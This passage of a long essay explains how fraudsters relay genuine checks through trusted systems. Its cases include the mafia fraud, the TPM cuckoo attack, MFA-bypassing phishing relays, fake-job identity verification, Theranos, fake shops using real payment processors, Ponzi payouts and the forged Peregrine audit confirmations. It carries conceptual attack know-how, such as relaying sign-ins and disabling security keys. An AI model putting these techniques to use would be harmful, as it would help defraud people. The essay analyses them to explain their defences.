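A puzzle often attributed to the mathematician John Conway asks how someone who barely knows the rules of chess can play two grandmasters at once without losing to both. The novice plays Black against one grandmaster, Anna, and White against the other, Boris. She waits for Anna's first move and plays it against Boris, then plays Boris's reply against Anna, and so on. Anna and Boris are in effect playing each other, so the novice either draws both games or wins one and loses one.

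Both grandmasters see expert moves and reasonably conclude that they are playing an expert, but their opponent didn't choose those moves. Anyone who relies on a check, of any kind, can make the same mistake by applying a correct answer about one person or machine to another. The fraudster behind the Dell emails had to get his own words into the message, but someone who relays a genuine answer doesn't have to change it.

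### The restaurant and the jeweller

In the 1980s the cryptographers Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir designed a way for the holder of a card or passport to prove her identity without revealing her secret. The issuing authority publishes a large number *n*, the product of two primes that it keeps to itself. It computes a number *m* from Alice's name and description, and gives her a secret *s* whose square leaves the remainder *m* when divided by *n*. Without the two primes, nobody can feasibly work out *s*. Alice's card then proves that it holds *s* in four steps, with all arithmetic done modulo *n*:

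1. The card picks a random number *r* and sends its square, *t* = *r*².
2. The verifier replies with a random bit *e*, either 0 or 1.
3. The card sends *a*, which is *r* if the bit was 0 and *r* × *s* if it was 1.
4. The verifier checks that *a*² equals *t* in the first case and *t* × *m* in the second.

A cheat who does not know *s* can prepare for only one of the two possible bits, so he passes one round half the time and 20 rounds about once in a million attempts. The verifier learns nothing that would help him impersonate Alice afterwards. Shamir said he could visit a Mafia-owned store a million times and the owners would still be unable to "misrepresent themselves as me".

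*Special Uses and Abuses of the Fiat-Shamir Passport Protocol* (Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio, 1987) took up Shamir's example and described an attack it called the mafia fraud. Alice eats in a mafia-owned restaurant. When she is ready to pay, the owner uses a secret radio link to alert an accomplice at a jeweller's shop, who chooses a diamond and claims to be Alice. Her card sends *t* to the restaurant's equipment, which radios it to the accomplice's card, which passes it to the jeweller. The jeweller's random bit travels back to Alice's card by the same route, and so does her card's answer to the jeweller. The jeweller and Alice's card both carry out every step properly, but the jeweller concludes that the accomplice is Alice.

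Shamir was right that the restaurant learns nothing it can use later. The fraud works only while Alice's card is responding, so the gang has to make the two transactions coincide. This is the fraud's main weakness, though the timing is easier to arrange with a regular customer. Desmedt and colleagues add that the fraud would fail if the jeweller compared the buyer with a unique physical description of Alice. But they argue that the four steps would then be a waste of time, since she could hand over *s* and nobody else would match the description. They conclude that the protocol identifies a secret instead of a person.

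### The cuckoo attack

The same problem arises when a user wants to know whether her own computer is safe. Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that can report which software the machine has loaded. As each program loads, software on the machine records its hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, in the chip's registers. To get a report, the user sends the chip a fresh random number from a device she already trusts, such as a phone. The chip signs that number and the hashes with its secret key, producing a report called an attestation. The phone then checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of approved software. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old report.

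The chip's manufacturer also supplies a certificate, which shows that the key belongs to a genuine TPM but not which computer that TPM is in. The computer scientist Bryan Parno explained how an attacker could use this gap in *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* (2008).

Suppose malware has infected Alice's laptop, and she uses her phone to request an attestation from the laptop's TPM. That attestation would reveal the malware, so the malware intercepts the request and forwards it to another computer, which the attacker owns and which runs only approved software. That computer's genuine TPM signs an accurate report, and the malware passes it back. Alice's phone finds a valid signature, a real manufacturer's certificate and the right fingerprints, so she types in her password, and the malware records it. Encrypting her secrets with the key in the certificate would not make her safer,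 because a TPM resists only software attacks and the attacker has physical possession of this one. Parno named this the cuckoo attack, after the bird that replaces other birds' eggs with its own.

To find the exact error in Alice's reasoning, Parno wrote it out in formal logic, with six axioms:

1. If Alice trusts a person who vouches for a computer's physical security, the computer is physically secure.
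2. A TPM in a physically insecure computer is untrustworthy.
3. A TPM in a physically secure computer is trustworthy.
4. A computer with a trustworthy TPM in it is trustworthy.
5. A computer with an untrustworthy TPM in it is untrustworthy.
6. If a computer reports that a particular TPM is inside it, that TPM is inside it.

He then added the facts of the case. Alice trusts herself and vouches for her laptop because nobody has opened it. The attacker's computer contains the attacker's TPM and is not physically secure. The malware makes the laptop report that it contains the attacker's TPM.

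Axiom 1 implies that the laptop is physically secure, and axiom 6 implies that it contains the attacker's TPM. It follows that the TPM is trustworthy (axiom 3) and that the laptop is too (axiom 4). But the same TPM is in the attacker's insecure computer, so the TPM is untrustworthy (axiom 2) and so is the laptop (axiom 5). The axioms therefore prove that the laptop both is and is not trustworthy. Alice would not notice the contradiction, because she does not know that the attacker's computer exists and can only conclude that the laptop is trustworthy. Parno blames axiom 6, which makes her rely on a report from the machine she suspects.

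Disconnecting the laptop from the network is not enough. An attacker who has the chip can extract its secret key and build the key into the malware, along with the certificate and a list of approved fingerprints. The malware can then produce valid attestations by itself. Removing the malware first would be circular, because Alice is using the TPM to find out whether there is any. Researchers had built a program called Pioneer that looks for malware by timing calculations that malware would slow down, but to use it, a user must disconnect from the network and know the details of her hardware.

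Parno concluded that Alice needs a secure channel to the right TPM chip. He considered a new socket wired directly to the TPM the safest option, but manufacturers would have to agree on it and build it. Existing USB and FireWire sockets would not be secure, because malware can interfere with what passes through them. A special button could start trustworthy code that connects her phone to the TPM, but malware could still deceive her if she plugged in the phone before pressing the button.

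Alice could also learn her own TPM's key from a source she trusts. The manufacturer could print a fingerprint of the key on the case, as a barcode or a string of characters. She would need a trustworthy device to read or receive it, and on a public computer an attacker could cover the label. The computer's start-up program could display the key, but many machines did not protect that program well, and a user could not tell which did. A third party could certify which TPM belongs to which computer, but it would have to find this out first and then describe the computer clearly enough for Alice to recognise it. Among the options that manufacturers might plausibly adopt, Parno preferred the printed string. *Trust Extension For Commodity Computers*, a later summary of his work, still recommends the printed string for the short term and the dedicated socket for the long term.

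### Timing the answer

Relaying an answer takes time, so a verifier may be able to detect the relay by timing the reply, a method called distance bounding. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. The question and the answer both have to travel between the verifier and the device, so each nanosecond of waiting allows for at most 15 centimetres of distance. If the answer arrives 20 nanoseconds after the question was sent, the device is no more than three metres away.

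The device also needs time to compute its answer. If the verifier allows one microsecond for this, an attacker with a much faster device can use nearly all of that time for the signal's round trip, and could be almost 150 metres away. Distance-bounding protocols therefore limit the timed computation as much as possible, often to a single bit.

A TPM is far too slow for this. Parno reports that it takes half a second or more to compute a signature, with a lot of variation, and that light could circle the Earth about four times in that time. A verifier could subtract the delay if it were constant, but it is unpredictable. *Trust Extension For Commodity Computers* gives signing times from 362 to 756 milliseconds, depending on the chip. If a verifier has to accept the slowest chip, an attacker with the fastest one has 394 milliseconds to spare, enough for light to travel 118,000 kilometres.

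Fink, Sherman and colleagues, in *Catching the Cuckoo* (2011), reduced the variation in timing by measuring one known machine many times. They imagined an attacker who steals a public kiosk and replaces it with an imposter that forwards each request to the stolen kiosk. The user has a smart card that already stores the real kiosk's key. The card requests a series of attestations and compares the total time with measurements made earlier under controlled conditions. From runs of 200 exchanges, they calculated that the attacker could add only about 0.8 milliseconds in total before the delay became detectable. To stay within that limit, he would need a connection of 14.8 gigabits per second. Wireless technology was too slow for this at the time, so he would need a cable, which somebody inspecting the kiosk might notice.

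That margin looks too optimistic. Fink and colleagues calculated it from the largest clusters of timings, but the times also jumped between clusters by about four milliseconds for the TPM and 0.6 seconds for the smart cards. They accept that false alarms are likely. They also tested the TPM and the smart cards separately rather than in one complete system.

Timing checks work better with hardware built for them. Thieves can steal a keyless car by relaying radio signals between the car and a key inside the owner's house. In tests of 698 keyless cars published in 2024, the German automobile club ADAC unlocked and started 629 of them with relay equipment. The cars that resisted used ultra-wideband radio, which measures how long the signal takes to travel.

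Even perfectly accurate timing shows only that something with the right key is nearby. It would not expose the malware Parno describes, because that malware has the extracted key and answers from Alice's own laptop.

### Phishing sites that relay a real sign-in

Email providers cannot use distance bounding, because their customers may sign in from anywhere. Fraudsters exploit this with adversary-in-the-middle phishing. The victim follows a link to the fraudster's site, which fetches Microsoft's real sign-in page and shows it to her. The site forwards her password to Microsoft, then forwards the second factor Microsoft asks for, such as a code from her phone. Microsoft then issues a session cookie, a small piece of data that keeps a browser signed in. The site keeps a copy, which lets the fraudster open her mailbox without her password or phone.

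Second factors are meant to make a stolen password useless. Here the check works as designed, and Microsoft correctly confirms that the account's owner has just typed the right code. But it then gives access to the fraudster, because the fraudster holds the connection.

IntelFusions' *Phishing service switches off security keys to beat MFA* (2026) describes a relay service that its operator rents to other criminals. The security company CloudSEK, which calls the service BigBear 2.0, gained administrator access to it in June 2026 and found records from 461 organisations in more than 40 countries. These included 4,148 session cookies, 1,032 passwords and 474 complete sign-ins in which the relay had defeated the second factor. The largest group was 151 IT service providers, where a single account may give a criminal access to the systems of many clients.

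The Hacker News' *Mirage2FA Surge Hits 4,500 US and EU Companies* (2026) reports more than 9,000 "potential" session thefts using a different kit, though some may not have succeeded. Mascellino's *AiTM Phishing Becomes Top Initial Access Threat to Law Firms* (2026) reports that relay phishing has become the most common way attackers get into law firms' systems. Cisco Talos found abuse of authentication in 65% of the incidents it handled in the second quarter of 2026, up from 35% in the first. That figure includes other methods, such as sending approval requests until a tired employee accepts one, so it does not measure how common relaying is.

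Cisco Talos recommends security keys that follow the FIDO2 standard, which protect the user even if she doesn't notice that a site is fake. Such a key creates a separate secret for each website. When the user signs in, her browser adds the domain it is actually connected to, and the key signs this together with the website's random challenge. On a phishing site, the browser finds no secret for that domain. Even if the browser sent a response, it would contain the wrong domain, and Microsoft would reject it.

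BigBear's operators get around this with code on their pages that turns off the security key option, so the victim falls back on a weaker method that the site can relay. A company is therefore fully protected only if its accounts refuse the weaker methods, and it then needs another way for employees who lose their keys to log in.

Cisco Talos also describes a criminal toolkit, ARToken, that doesn't need a relay site. It abuses a sign-in procedure meant for devices without a convenient keyboard, such as televisions. The device displays a short code, which its owner enters on Microsoft's real page using a phone or computer. A fraudster starts this procedure on his own device and sends the code to a victim with a plausible reason to enter it. When she enters it on Microsoft's page and passes the second-factor check, his device gets access to her account. A security key does not prevent this,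 because she is on Microsoft's real site. Cisco Talos advises companies to monitor these sign-ins and set conditions on access. A company whose staff never use the procedure can presumably block it.

### Identity checks for jobs that do not exist

Some fraudsters need a real person to pass an identity check for them. *Phishing & co* (2025), from Germany's financial regulator BaFin, describes how they find one. They advertise a job, often on a website that imitates a well-known company, and ask applicants for personal details and photographs of their identity cards. Meanwhile, the fraudsters apply to a bank for an account in the applicant's name, giving contact details that only they can use. The bank requires a video call where the customer shows an identity document and answers a few questions. The fraudsters tell the applicant that a "partner bank" has to verify new employees, or that testing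 the video service is a trial assignment.

The bank's staff then see a real person with a matching, valid document. They correctly identify the applicant but wrongly infer that she will control the account. She believes that the call concerns a job. Afterwards the fraudsters use the account to launder money or to collect payments from customers of fake shops. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg's *Gefälschte Stellenanzeigen* (2025), a warning from a German consumer organisation, points out that when the police investigate, the evidence leads them to the applicant.

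In *Asked to Verify Your Identity?* (2021), the Identity Theft Resource Center, a US non-profit that helps victims of identity theft, reported that fake employers were asking job applicants for copies of their driving licences and selfies. Other fake employers sent applicants to the real website of ID.me, a company that verifies identities for many US state agencies, to upload their documents, and then asked for the login. A criminal with that login may be able to use government services as the victim. The centre was still warning about requests for ID.me logins in June 2026, in *Fraudulent Job Offers & Email Scams*.

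In ABC10's *ID.me warns of employment scams on social media*, a Tennessee woman says a job advertisement on Facebook led her through an ID.me application. She soon heard from the unemployment agencies of Illinois and California, though she had not applied for anything in either state. One message asked her to verify her identity. She looked up the sender, saw that it dealt with unemployment benefits and stopped. The site she had used may not have belonged to ID.me, since criminals also imitate the company.

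*What You Should Know about Unemployment Scammers*, from California's unemployment agency, the EDD, tells people not to verify with ID.me if somebody offers them a job or a cash prize for doing so, and explains that ID.me handles only the identity step. The North Carolina Division of Employment Security warns people who are asked to complete ID.me but have not claimed benefits that somebody may have filed a claim in their name. It tells them to report it and not complete the verification. The Texas Attorney General's *Unemployment Benefits Identity Theft* gives the same advice. Passing the check would presumably help the fraudulent claim, even if the victim did so honestly to clear up a mistake, because it would confirm to the agency that the claimant is real.

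### Theranos and other companies' analysers

Theranos claimed that its portable analyser could run a comprehensive range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2018) accused the company, its founder Elizabeth Holmes and its former president Ramesh Balwani of deceiving investors. Fortune (2018) reported that Theranos and Holmes settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Juries convicted Holmes and Balwani of fraud in 2022.

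Theranos offered more than 200 tests. According to the complaint, as quoted by BioPharma Dive, it ran at most 12 of them on an earlier model of its own device and about 50 to 60 on other makers' analysers that it had modified. It relied on other companies' equipment for the rest. It never used its newer "miniLab" on patients' samples in its clinical laboratory. Press Herald also reports an allegation that Holmes and Balwani had engineers modify commercial machines before the first drugstore opened, and never told their commercial partners.

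Theranos made the same substitution in its demonstrations for investors. The Los Angeles Times (2018) describes how Holmes showed them the company's small analysers before someone took blood from their fingers. Staff then put the sample into the machine or took it away for processing. The investors believed a Theranos analyser was testing their blood, but the company often used another maker's machine.

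A suspicious investor might have sent a second sample to an independent laboratory to check Theranos's result. If Theranos had used a good commercial analyser, the two results would have agreed, and he would have become more confident in Theranos's own machine, which hadn't tested his blood. To find this out, he needed to follow his sample from the finger prick to the result. The modified analysers are a less clear case, because the maker's evidence of accuracy may no longer have applied once Theranos had altered them to work with small samples.

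### An answer that names its subject and purpose

In a 2001 discussion of the mafia fraud, Dimitrios Petropoulos suggested that verifiers should sign their questions. Alice's card would then detect that a question in the restaurant came from a jeweller, and would not answer. But Marc, in *Zero Knowledge Identity Proofs*, warned that without a further precaution the restaurant could pass off the jeweller's question as its own just by replacing his signature.

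Including the payee's name in the card's answer is safer. Alice's card could sign the random number from the question together with a statement that she is paying this restaurant $60 for dinner. The restaurant could not change the statement without making the signature invalid, and the jeweller would see that the payment was not for his diamond. The card would also have to show Alice the payee and the amount on its own screen before signing. Otherwise the restaurant could send it a statement about the diamond to sign instead.

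FIDO2 security keys automatically include the website's name in their answer, which is why fraudsters try to turn them off. Stating the purpose is harder to automate, since somebody has to understand it. A bank could begin each video call by telling the applicant that she is opening an account and showing her the telephone number and email address attached to it. She might notice that neither is hers. But BaFin reports that fraudsters already instruct applicants to lie if the bank asks questions, so some victims would probably accept this as part of the "test" too.

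The name also has to come from someone other than the claimant. A laboratory report can state which analyser produced each result, but Theranos would have written its own reports. Some fake shops record their customers' payments as made to a different website. For the same reason, signed receipts for an AI agent's tool calls would have to come from outside the AI model. Whoever relies on the check must also be able to match the name to the thing in front of them. In Fink and colleagues' example, the user knew the kiosk's key and received an answer signed with it, but the attacker had the kiosk itself.

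## Real payment systems behind fake shops and investment schemes

The operators of the Peruvian loan site built their own form to collect card details. Many fake shops instead send customers to a real payment service, such as PayPal. The fraudster gets money at once, without having to find a use for a stolen card number, and customers pay on a page they know from honest shops. Fraudulent investment schemes also use real payments when they send victims some of their money back to win their trust.

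### How a card payment reaches a shop

The OCC's *Merchant Processing* (2014), a handbook from the US regulator of national banks, describes four parties to an ordinary Visa or Mastercard payment: the cardholder, the bank that issued the card (the issuer), the shop (the merchant) and the bank that handles the shop's card payments (the acquirer). When a customer pays, the shop sends the card details and the amount to the acquirer, or to a processor that works for it. The card network passes them to the issuer, which approves or declines the payment. The issuer later sends the money through the network to the acquirer, which pays the shop.

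The issuer decides whether to approve a payment by looking at the cardholder's account. It may decline if, for example, somebody has reported the card stolen or the customer is over the credit limit. Like the Google sign-in, this checks the customer and gives them almost no information about the shop.

A shop is checked when it opens a merchant account, which lets it accept cards. Small shops often get one through a payment facilitator, a company that signs up merchants under its own contract with an acquirer. Payment services give each merchant a unique merchant ID, which shows whose account should receive the money.

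According to the OCC, an acquirer should at least require a signed application, inspect the premises or otherwise verify the business, obtain credit reports, and ask for bank and trade references. It should also search MATCH, a shared list of merchants whose accounts other acquirers have closed. An online shop's website must show a customer service number, delivery times and a refund policy, among other things. But many acquirers do much less for merchants they consider low-risk.

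These checks largely protect the acquirer. A customer who never receives the goods can ask the issuer to reverse the payment (a chargeback). If the shop cannot repay the money, the acquirer has to, and the OCC warns that chargebacks from one fraudulent merchant can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars a day. The acquirer therefore wants to know whether the business exists and could cover its chargebacks, but it cannot test whether a new shop will send what it sells.

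Lessard, Blackburn and colleagues (2026), in *Distance from the Truth*, list what each of these checks does not establish. Someone with no authority to act for a company may submit its real registration. Confirming an owner's identity does not show that the applicant named all the owners. The five work for ChainIT, which sells a system meant to close such gaps, and they say their examples do not show how often each problem occurs. They also cite an older US case in which a fraud ring with more than 7,000 invented identities opened merchant accounts for "dozens of sham companies". When the accounts were closed, the ring formed new companies and applied again. Confirmed losses exceeded $200 million, though the ring ran up charges on its own fraudulent cards instead of cheating shoppers.

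### What shoppers infer from a familiar checkout

People associate payment brands with safety. CXL Institute, a marketing research firm, studied the badges that websites display and found that Visa, Mastercard and PayPal were among the marks people trusted most when paying online. But it is less clear that a familiar payment brand makes people trust an unknown shop. Cardoso (2017) tested this idea in *Online payments strategy* with 324 people, most of them aged 18 to 25. She expected a reputable payment provider to increase trust, but concluded that a new shop does best by combining security seals with a payment provider of low reputation.

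Price may matter more to shoppers than card payment or trust badges. In *Safe or Scam?* (2024), Schrittwieser, Ekelhart and colleagues asked 646 people to buy a backpack from one of three invented shops. The "obvious scam" shop had spelling mistakes, no company details and an error code in place of its terms and conditions, but it took credit cards and charged less. It made 318 sales. The trustworthy shop made 178, and a better disguised scam shop, where only payment in advance worked, made 149. Only 36 people clicked on a trust badge to see whether it was real. A working checkout may persuade people mainly by giving them no reason to stop. However, the participants risked nothing because they used fake payment details, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of card payment from that of price.

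### Following fake shops to the payment page

Bitaab, Karimi and colleagues, in *SCAMMAGNIFIER* (2025), used merchant IDs to find out who was collecting the money. Their software took a daily list of newly registered web domains, waited 14 days for the sites to open, and collected 1,155,237 shopping domains between May 2023 and June 2024. A machine learning program classed 46,746 of them as fraudulent. Experts examined 1,000 of these and found that 23 were not fraudulent, so around 1,000 of the 46,746 may have been honest shops.

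The software then chose a product, put it in the cart, entered an invented address and pressed the payment button. On the payment page it recorded the merchant ID and stopped without paying. It completed 41,863 of these checkouts and found 5,278 merchant IDs, of which 4,484 belonged to a single legitimate payment provider that the paper does not name. Many shops shared an ID, so the 4,484 included only 2,790 distinct IDs.

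Only about one in eight completed checkouts produced an ID. The team reviewed 500 of the sites without one and found that 46% accepted only card payments handled on the shop's own server, where an outsider cannot see which company processes them. Some of these shops may only have been collecting card numbers. In another 29% of the reviewed sites, the software had missed an ID that was there. Other sites had broken buttons or asked for payment through WhatsApp. The study therefore doesn't show what share of fake shops use a real payment service.

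The payment provider confirmed the findings, searched its records for other sites that had used the same accounts, and found 14,394 domains. Ten merchant IDs accounted for more than half of them, and one was connected to 974. About a fifth of the shops took their first payment within ten days of registering their domain.

Bitaab and colleagues think that fraudsters share IDs because payment companies ask for business details, personal identification and a bank account, which makes a new ID hard to get. If so, the check hinders them. But once the provider had checked a merchant, the merchant could connect one shop after another to the same account, and customers of the 974th shop saw the same payment page as customers of the first.

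### A different shop at the checkout

A payment provider can see which website a customer came from, because browsers normally pass this information to the next page. In 263 of the shops, the payment button led through a second website on the way to the payment page, so the provider saw only the second site. Bitaab and colleagues suspect that the fraudsters did this to avoid detection. Some shops switched between several intermediate sites.

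Transaction laundering means putting one business's sales through another's merchant account. Recorded Future's *Market Opportunities and Advanced Strategies Increase the Impact and Resilience* (2025) explains that it works because acquirers largely assume that applicants describe their business in good faith. The applicant gives the address of a harmless website, the acquirer reviews that site, and the victims shop on a different one. Recorded Future sells data about fraudulent merchants, so it has an interest in showing that the usual checks miss them, but the payment provider's records in the ScamMagnifier study support its general account.

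Recorded Future's *Brand impersonation, online ads, and malicious merchants help purchase scam network* (2025) describes 71 probable scam shops that shared twelve merchant accounts. The company's analysts found them by starting from one fake shop that imitated a German discount retailer. One account had the category code for pet shops and a matching website on record, but it took payments for three other sites, including one whose web address resembled that of the fashion brand DKNY.

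The harmless website can also help the fraudster after the sale. One subscription scam hid the recurring charge on the site victims saw but displayed it on the site linked to the merchant account. Recorded Future thinks this probably makes disputes harder to settle. An investigator who opened the linked site would find clear terms and might conclude that the customer had not read them.

### Why the bank sees a normal purchase

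Banks have software that looks for suspicious card payments, but much of it is there to catch thieves who use somebody else's card. In a fake shop, the right person is using her own card and wants the payment to go through. Recorded Future says that such payments look legitimate to the issuer until the customer discovers the deception and reports it. The issuer's approval is correct as far as it goes, since the cardholder did agree to pay. (A signed payment authorisation for an AI agent would have the same limit, because it records the customer's consent and not the seller's honesty.)

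Victims usually report a fake shop late. Someone who has ordered a coat waits for it to arrive, then perhaps writes to the shop and waits again. Her bank can warn the card network only after she complains, and other banks might hear about the merchant only after that. Fraudsters plan for this delay. They keep spare domains ready for when a shop is shut down, and they rotate merchant accounts among their shops so that no account becomes closely tied to a single shop.

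### Payouts that persuade

An investor, unlike a shopper, can test a scheme by asking for some of the money back. A fraudster who expects a larger deposit later can afford to pay, so a successful withdrawal doesn't prove the scheme is genuine. It still seems like much better evidence than an entry in a company register, because a fraudster would presumably rather keep the money.

Charles Ponzi's scheme showed how well real payments can attract money. The US Supreme Court set out the sums in *Cunningham v. Brown* (1924). Ponzi started in Boston in December 1919 with $150. He said he was making large profits by trading international postal coupons, and promised lenders $150 in 90 days for every $100 they lent him. He paid after only 45 days. Within eight months he had taken in $9,582,000 and owed $14,374,000 in return. He had invested none of it, and paid earlier lenders with money from later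 ones.

The early lenders who collected their $150 received real money, sooner than promised. The payment showed only that Ponzi had $150 that day, but they and many people who heard about it concluded that he had earned the money. In fact, every payout left less for everyone else. Ponzi also paid his agents a 10% commission, so each $100 that came in committed him to paying out $160.

The last people to be paid also couldn't count on keeping the money. When a newspaper declared Ponzi insolvent in August 1920, lenders rushed to his office. Some got back what they had put in before his main bank account ran out of money a week later. The Supreme Court ruled that these lenders had to return the money so that all the victims could share what was left.

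Cryptocurrency scams use the same method on one victim at a time. In the "pig butchering" scams described earlier, some of which also advertise a FinCEN registration, the victim sees invented profits on a fake trading platform. If she asks to withdraw a few hundred dollars, the money may really arrive in her account at an ordinary cryptocurrency exchange. She then deposits much more. When she tries to withdraw a large sum, the platform demands a "tax" or fee first, and she gets nothing.

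For *How Do Crypto Flows Finance Slavery?* (2024), the finance researchers John Griffin and Kevin Mei searched public cryptocurrency records for these payouts and found more than 104,000 small payments that may have served to win victims' trust. The records don't show motives, so some of the payments may have had another purpose. Still, the finding suggests that payouts are a routine expense for the scammers.

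A successful small withdrawal is weak evidence that a large one will succeed, because the scammer has reason to pay out the small sum and keep the large one. Testing slightly larger sums doesn't solve the problem, since the victim can't know at what amount the scammer will prefer to keep the money.

Some fake shops in Japan steal from customers a second time by pretending to refund them. Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency warned in February 2025 about sellers who offer a refund through a real mobile payment app, then guide the customer through steps that send the seller money instead. *Uncovering Black-hat SEO based fake E-commerce scam groups from their redirectors* (2025) found that several groups of fake shops used this trick. The app correctly carries out the transfer the customer enters, but she thinks she is receiving money.

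### Checking the payee's name

When a customer made a bank transfer, she typed a name and an account number, but the bank generally used to rely only on the number. A fraudster could therefore write "Smith Builders" on an invoice with his own account number. In 2020, the largest British banks introduced a check called Confirmation of Payee. Before the customer sends the money, her bank asks the receiving bank whether the name belongs to the account. She may be told that the name matches, closely matches or doesn't match, or that the bank couldn't check. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check, verification of payee, free of charge.

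A match shows that the account number and the name belong together. That helps against typing errors and against criminals who intercept a builder's invoice and change the account number. It does not show that the account holder is honest or is the person giving the instructions. The job applicants BaFin described had unknowingly opened bank accounts in their own names for fraudsters. A fraudster who uses such an account only has to give victims the applicant's name, perhaps explaining that she is the company's bookkeeper, and their banks will report a match. A fake shop with an account in its own company's name does not need such an explanation.

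Evidence that a name match falsely reassures people is mostly indirect. According to UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, purchase scams made up about two thirds of the 2023 cases in which fraudsters tricked people into making a transfer. In these scams, the victim pays for goods that never arrive, and the seller often has no need to hide the account holder's name. The largest banks had been running the name check for about three years by then, so a very common kind of fraud can continue alongside it. However, UK Finance's totals do not show how many victims saw a match or whether it influenced them.

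As with FinCEN's register, a bad result is more informative than a good one. A customer who sees "no match" when paying her builder has a strong reason to phone him. But honest businesses also cause mismatches, for instance by trading under one name and banking under another. Customers who have dismissed several harmless warnings may also dismiss a warning of real fraud, especially if the fraudster has told them to expect it.

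### What a real payment leaves behind

A familiar checkout does give the shopper a chance of getting her money back. European Consumer Centre Germany's *Beware of rip-offs* (2026) advises people to pay unknown shops by credit card or direct debit, and warns that a bank transfer cannot be reversed once it has reached the recipient's account. Euroconsumers, a group of consumer organisations, says that PayPal and Visa will start a procedure to recover the money, but that recovery isn't guaranteed. In the United States, federal rules give a credit card customer 60 days from receiving the statement to dispute a charge, and the card networks may allow longer. So a shopper who sees a PayPal page can reasonably think she may be able to undo the payment, but she can't conclude from it that the shop is honest.

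The page has to work, however. The European Consumer Centre warns about shops that display several payment methods but accept only cash or an instant transfer, so a card logo doesn't show that a shop takes cards. Some fraudsters accept safer payments but try to keep victims from using the formal refund procedure. Bitaab and colleagues found that fake shops offered complaining customers direct repayments or store credit, which kept their official refund rates low. A few real refunds may cost a fraudster much less than losing a merchant account.

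Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of fraudulent domestic transfers, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. This gives the receiving bank a reason to look more closely at its own customers, which the name check alone did not.

Real payments also help investigators. A fraudster can replace a web domain in minutes, but a merchant account takes time and documents to set up, so fraudsters tend to use the same account for many shops. Bitaab and colleagues built a browser extension that compares a shop's merchant ID with those of known fake shops. Volunteers used it on 497 websites, and experts judged 86 of them to be fraudulent. The original program, which judged sites by their appearance and other public information, had caught 51 of these. Adding the merchant IDs raised this to 66 without any more false alarms. The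 extension missed the other 20 because the database did not yet contain their merchant IDs, so somebody has to recognise at least one shop in a group before the method can find the rest.

Payment companies can stop the money for a whole group of fake shops at once. *Shopping scam sprawled across thousands of websites* (Warminsky, 2024) describes an operation that hacked more than 1,000 legitimate websites to attract customers to 121 fake shops. It took tens of millions of dollars over five years. The shops collected payments through four outside processors. Researchers at the security company HUMAN largely disrupted the operation by alerting those processors and the police, but warned that the fraudsters were already looking for new methods.

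## Audits in which the fraudster controlled the confirmation

Ponzi's lenders could see that he paid people, but not how much money he had left. Checking how much money a company has is part of its auditor's job. The auditor examines the accounts and gives an opinion on their accuracy, which investors, lenders and regulators rely on. To check the cash figure, the auditor normally asks the bank. At the American broker Peregrine Financial Group, the owner controlled communication between the auditor and the bank for years.

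### Why auditors write to the bank

A company can alter its bank statements before showing them to its auditor. An audit confirmation is meant to guard against this. The auditor sends the bank a form that names an account and a date, and a bank officer fills it in, signs it and returns it directly to the auditor. *AS 2310* (2023), the confirmation standard of the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, says that evidence from a knowledgeable outside source is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company.

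Some confirmation forms state the balance and ask the bank to confirm it. Others leave the amount blank for the bank to fill in, which may produce better evidence, but fewer people reply because it takes more effort. A third kind asks for a reply only if the figure is wrong, so a missing reply may mean that the figure is right or that nobody opened the letter. The PCAOB considers this kind much weaker evidence and does not accept it as sufficient by itself.

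Investors rely on the auditor's opinion, and the auditor relies on the bank's confirmation. Anyone who can forge that confirmation can therefore get a real auditor to approve a false figure.

### The post office box in Cedar Falls

Russell Wasendorf founded Peregrine, a futures broker, in 1990. Futures are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Customers deposit money with a futures broker to cover possible losses, and US law requires the broker to keep that money separate from its own. Peregrine said it held much of its customers' money in an account at U.S. Bank in Cedar Falls, Iowa.

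In a statement he signed in July 2012, Wasendorf wrote that he had run short of capital early in his career and decided to cheat instead of going out of business. Foley reports in *Prosecutor* that Wasendorf had the bank's statements delivered to him unopened and that nobody else at the firm could see the account online. He used a scanner, software and a printer to make copies with false balances. Fox (2012), whose company sells electronic confirmations, quotes him as saying he gave the forgeries to the accounting department within a few hours of receiving the real statements.

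A letter to the bank would have exposed the forged statements, so in 2006 Wasendorf rented a post office box in U.S. Bank's name and put its address on the statements. Auditors wrote to the box, and he sent back forms showing, in his words, "the amount I needed to show".

Peregrine's auditor, Jeannie Veraja-Snelling, worked alone. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures trading, later barred her from practising before it. According to a press release summarising the order (CFTC, 2013), she let Peregrine's accounting staff prepare the confirmation request and decide who should receive it. They gave her the form and an envelope, which she posted herself. The request went to Wasendorf's box, and he forged a bank employee's signature on it and returned it. Peregrine's certified accounts for 2011 overstated its funds by more than $215 million.

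The National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulatory body, was deceived the same way in its own inspections. It prepared and posted its own confirmation requests, but it took the address from a letter that appeared to come from U.S. Bank. The NFA's president told the US Senate that the post office box did not seem odd, because many banks use one to manage the large number of confirmation requests they receive (*Testimony of Daniel J. Roth*, 2012).

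### A true answer that changed nothing

The CFTC's *Complaint Seeking Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2013), filed against U.S. Bank, alleges that in May 2011 an employee of the real bank completed one of the NFA's forms and returned it with the correct balance of $7.1 million. She also told Wasendorf about it and gave him a copy. He changed the balance to $218,650,550 and sent his version to the NFA.

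The NFA now had two contradictory answers, and it accepted the false one. An independent review that the NFA commissioned after the collapse found that the supervisor had not compared the bank's figure with Peregrine's documents. The junior auditor who handled the paperwork accepted the "corrected" form without question and never escalated the matter, assuming the supervisor would deal with it. RCM Alternatives' *PFGBest Update* (2013), a critical summary by a firm in the industry, adds that 18 of the 23 NFA employees who audited Peregrine between 1995 and 2012 had come straight from college.

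Accounting Today's *The End of a 20-Year-Old Fraud* asks why nobody telephoned the bank. When senators asked the same question, the regulator answered that a call is weaker evidence than a written confirmation. That may be a sensible rule when there is one document and one call, but the NFA had two contradictory documents. Calling the bank at a number the NFA had looked up itself would probably have shown which one was false.

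### How the fraud ended

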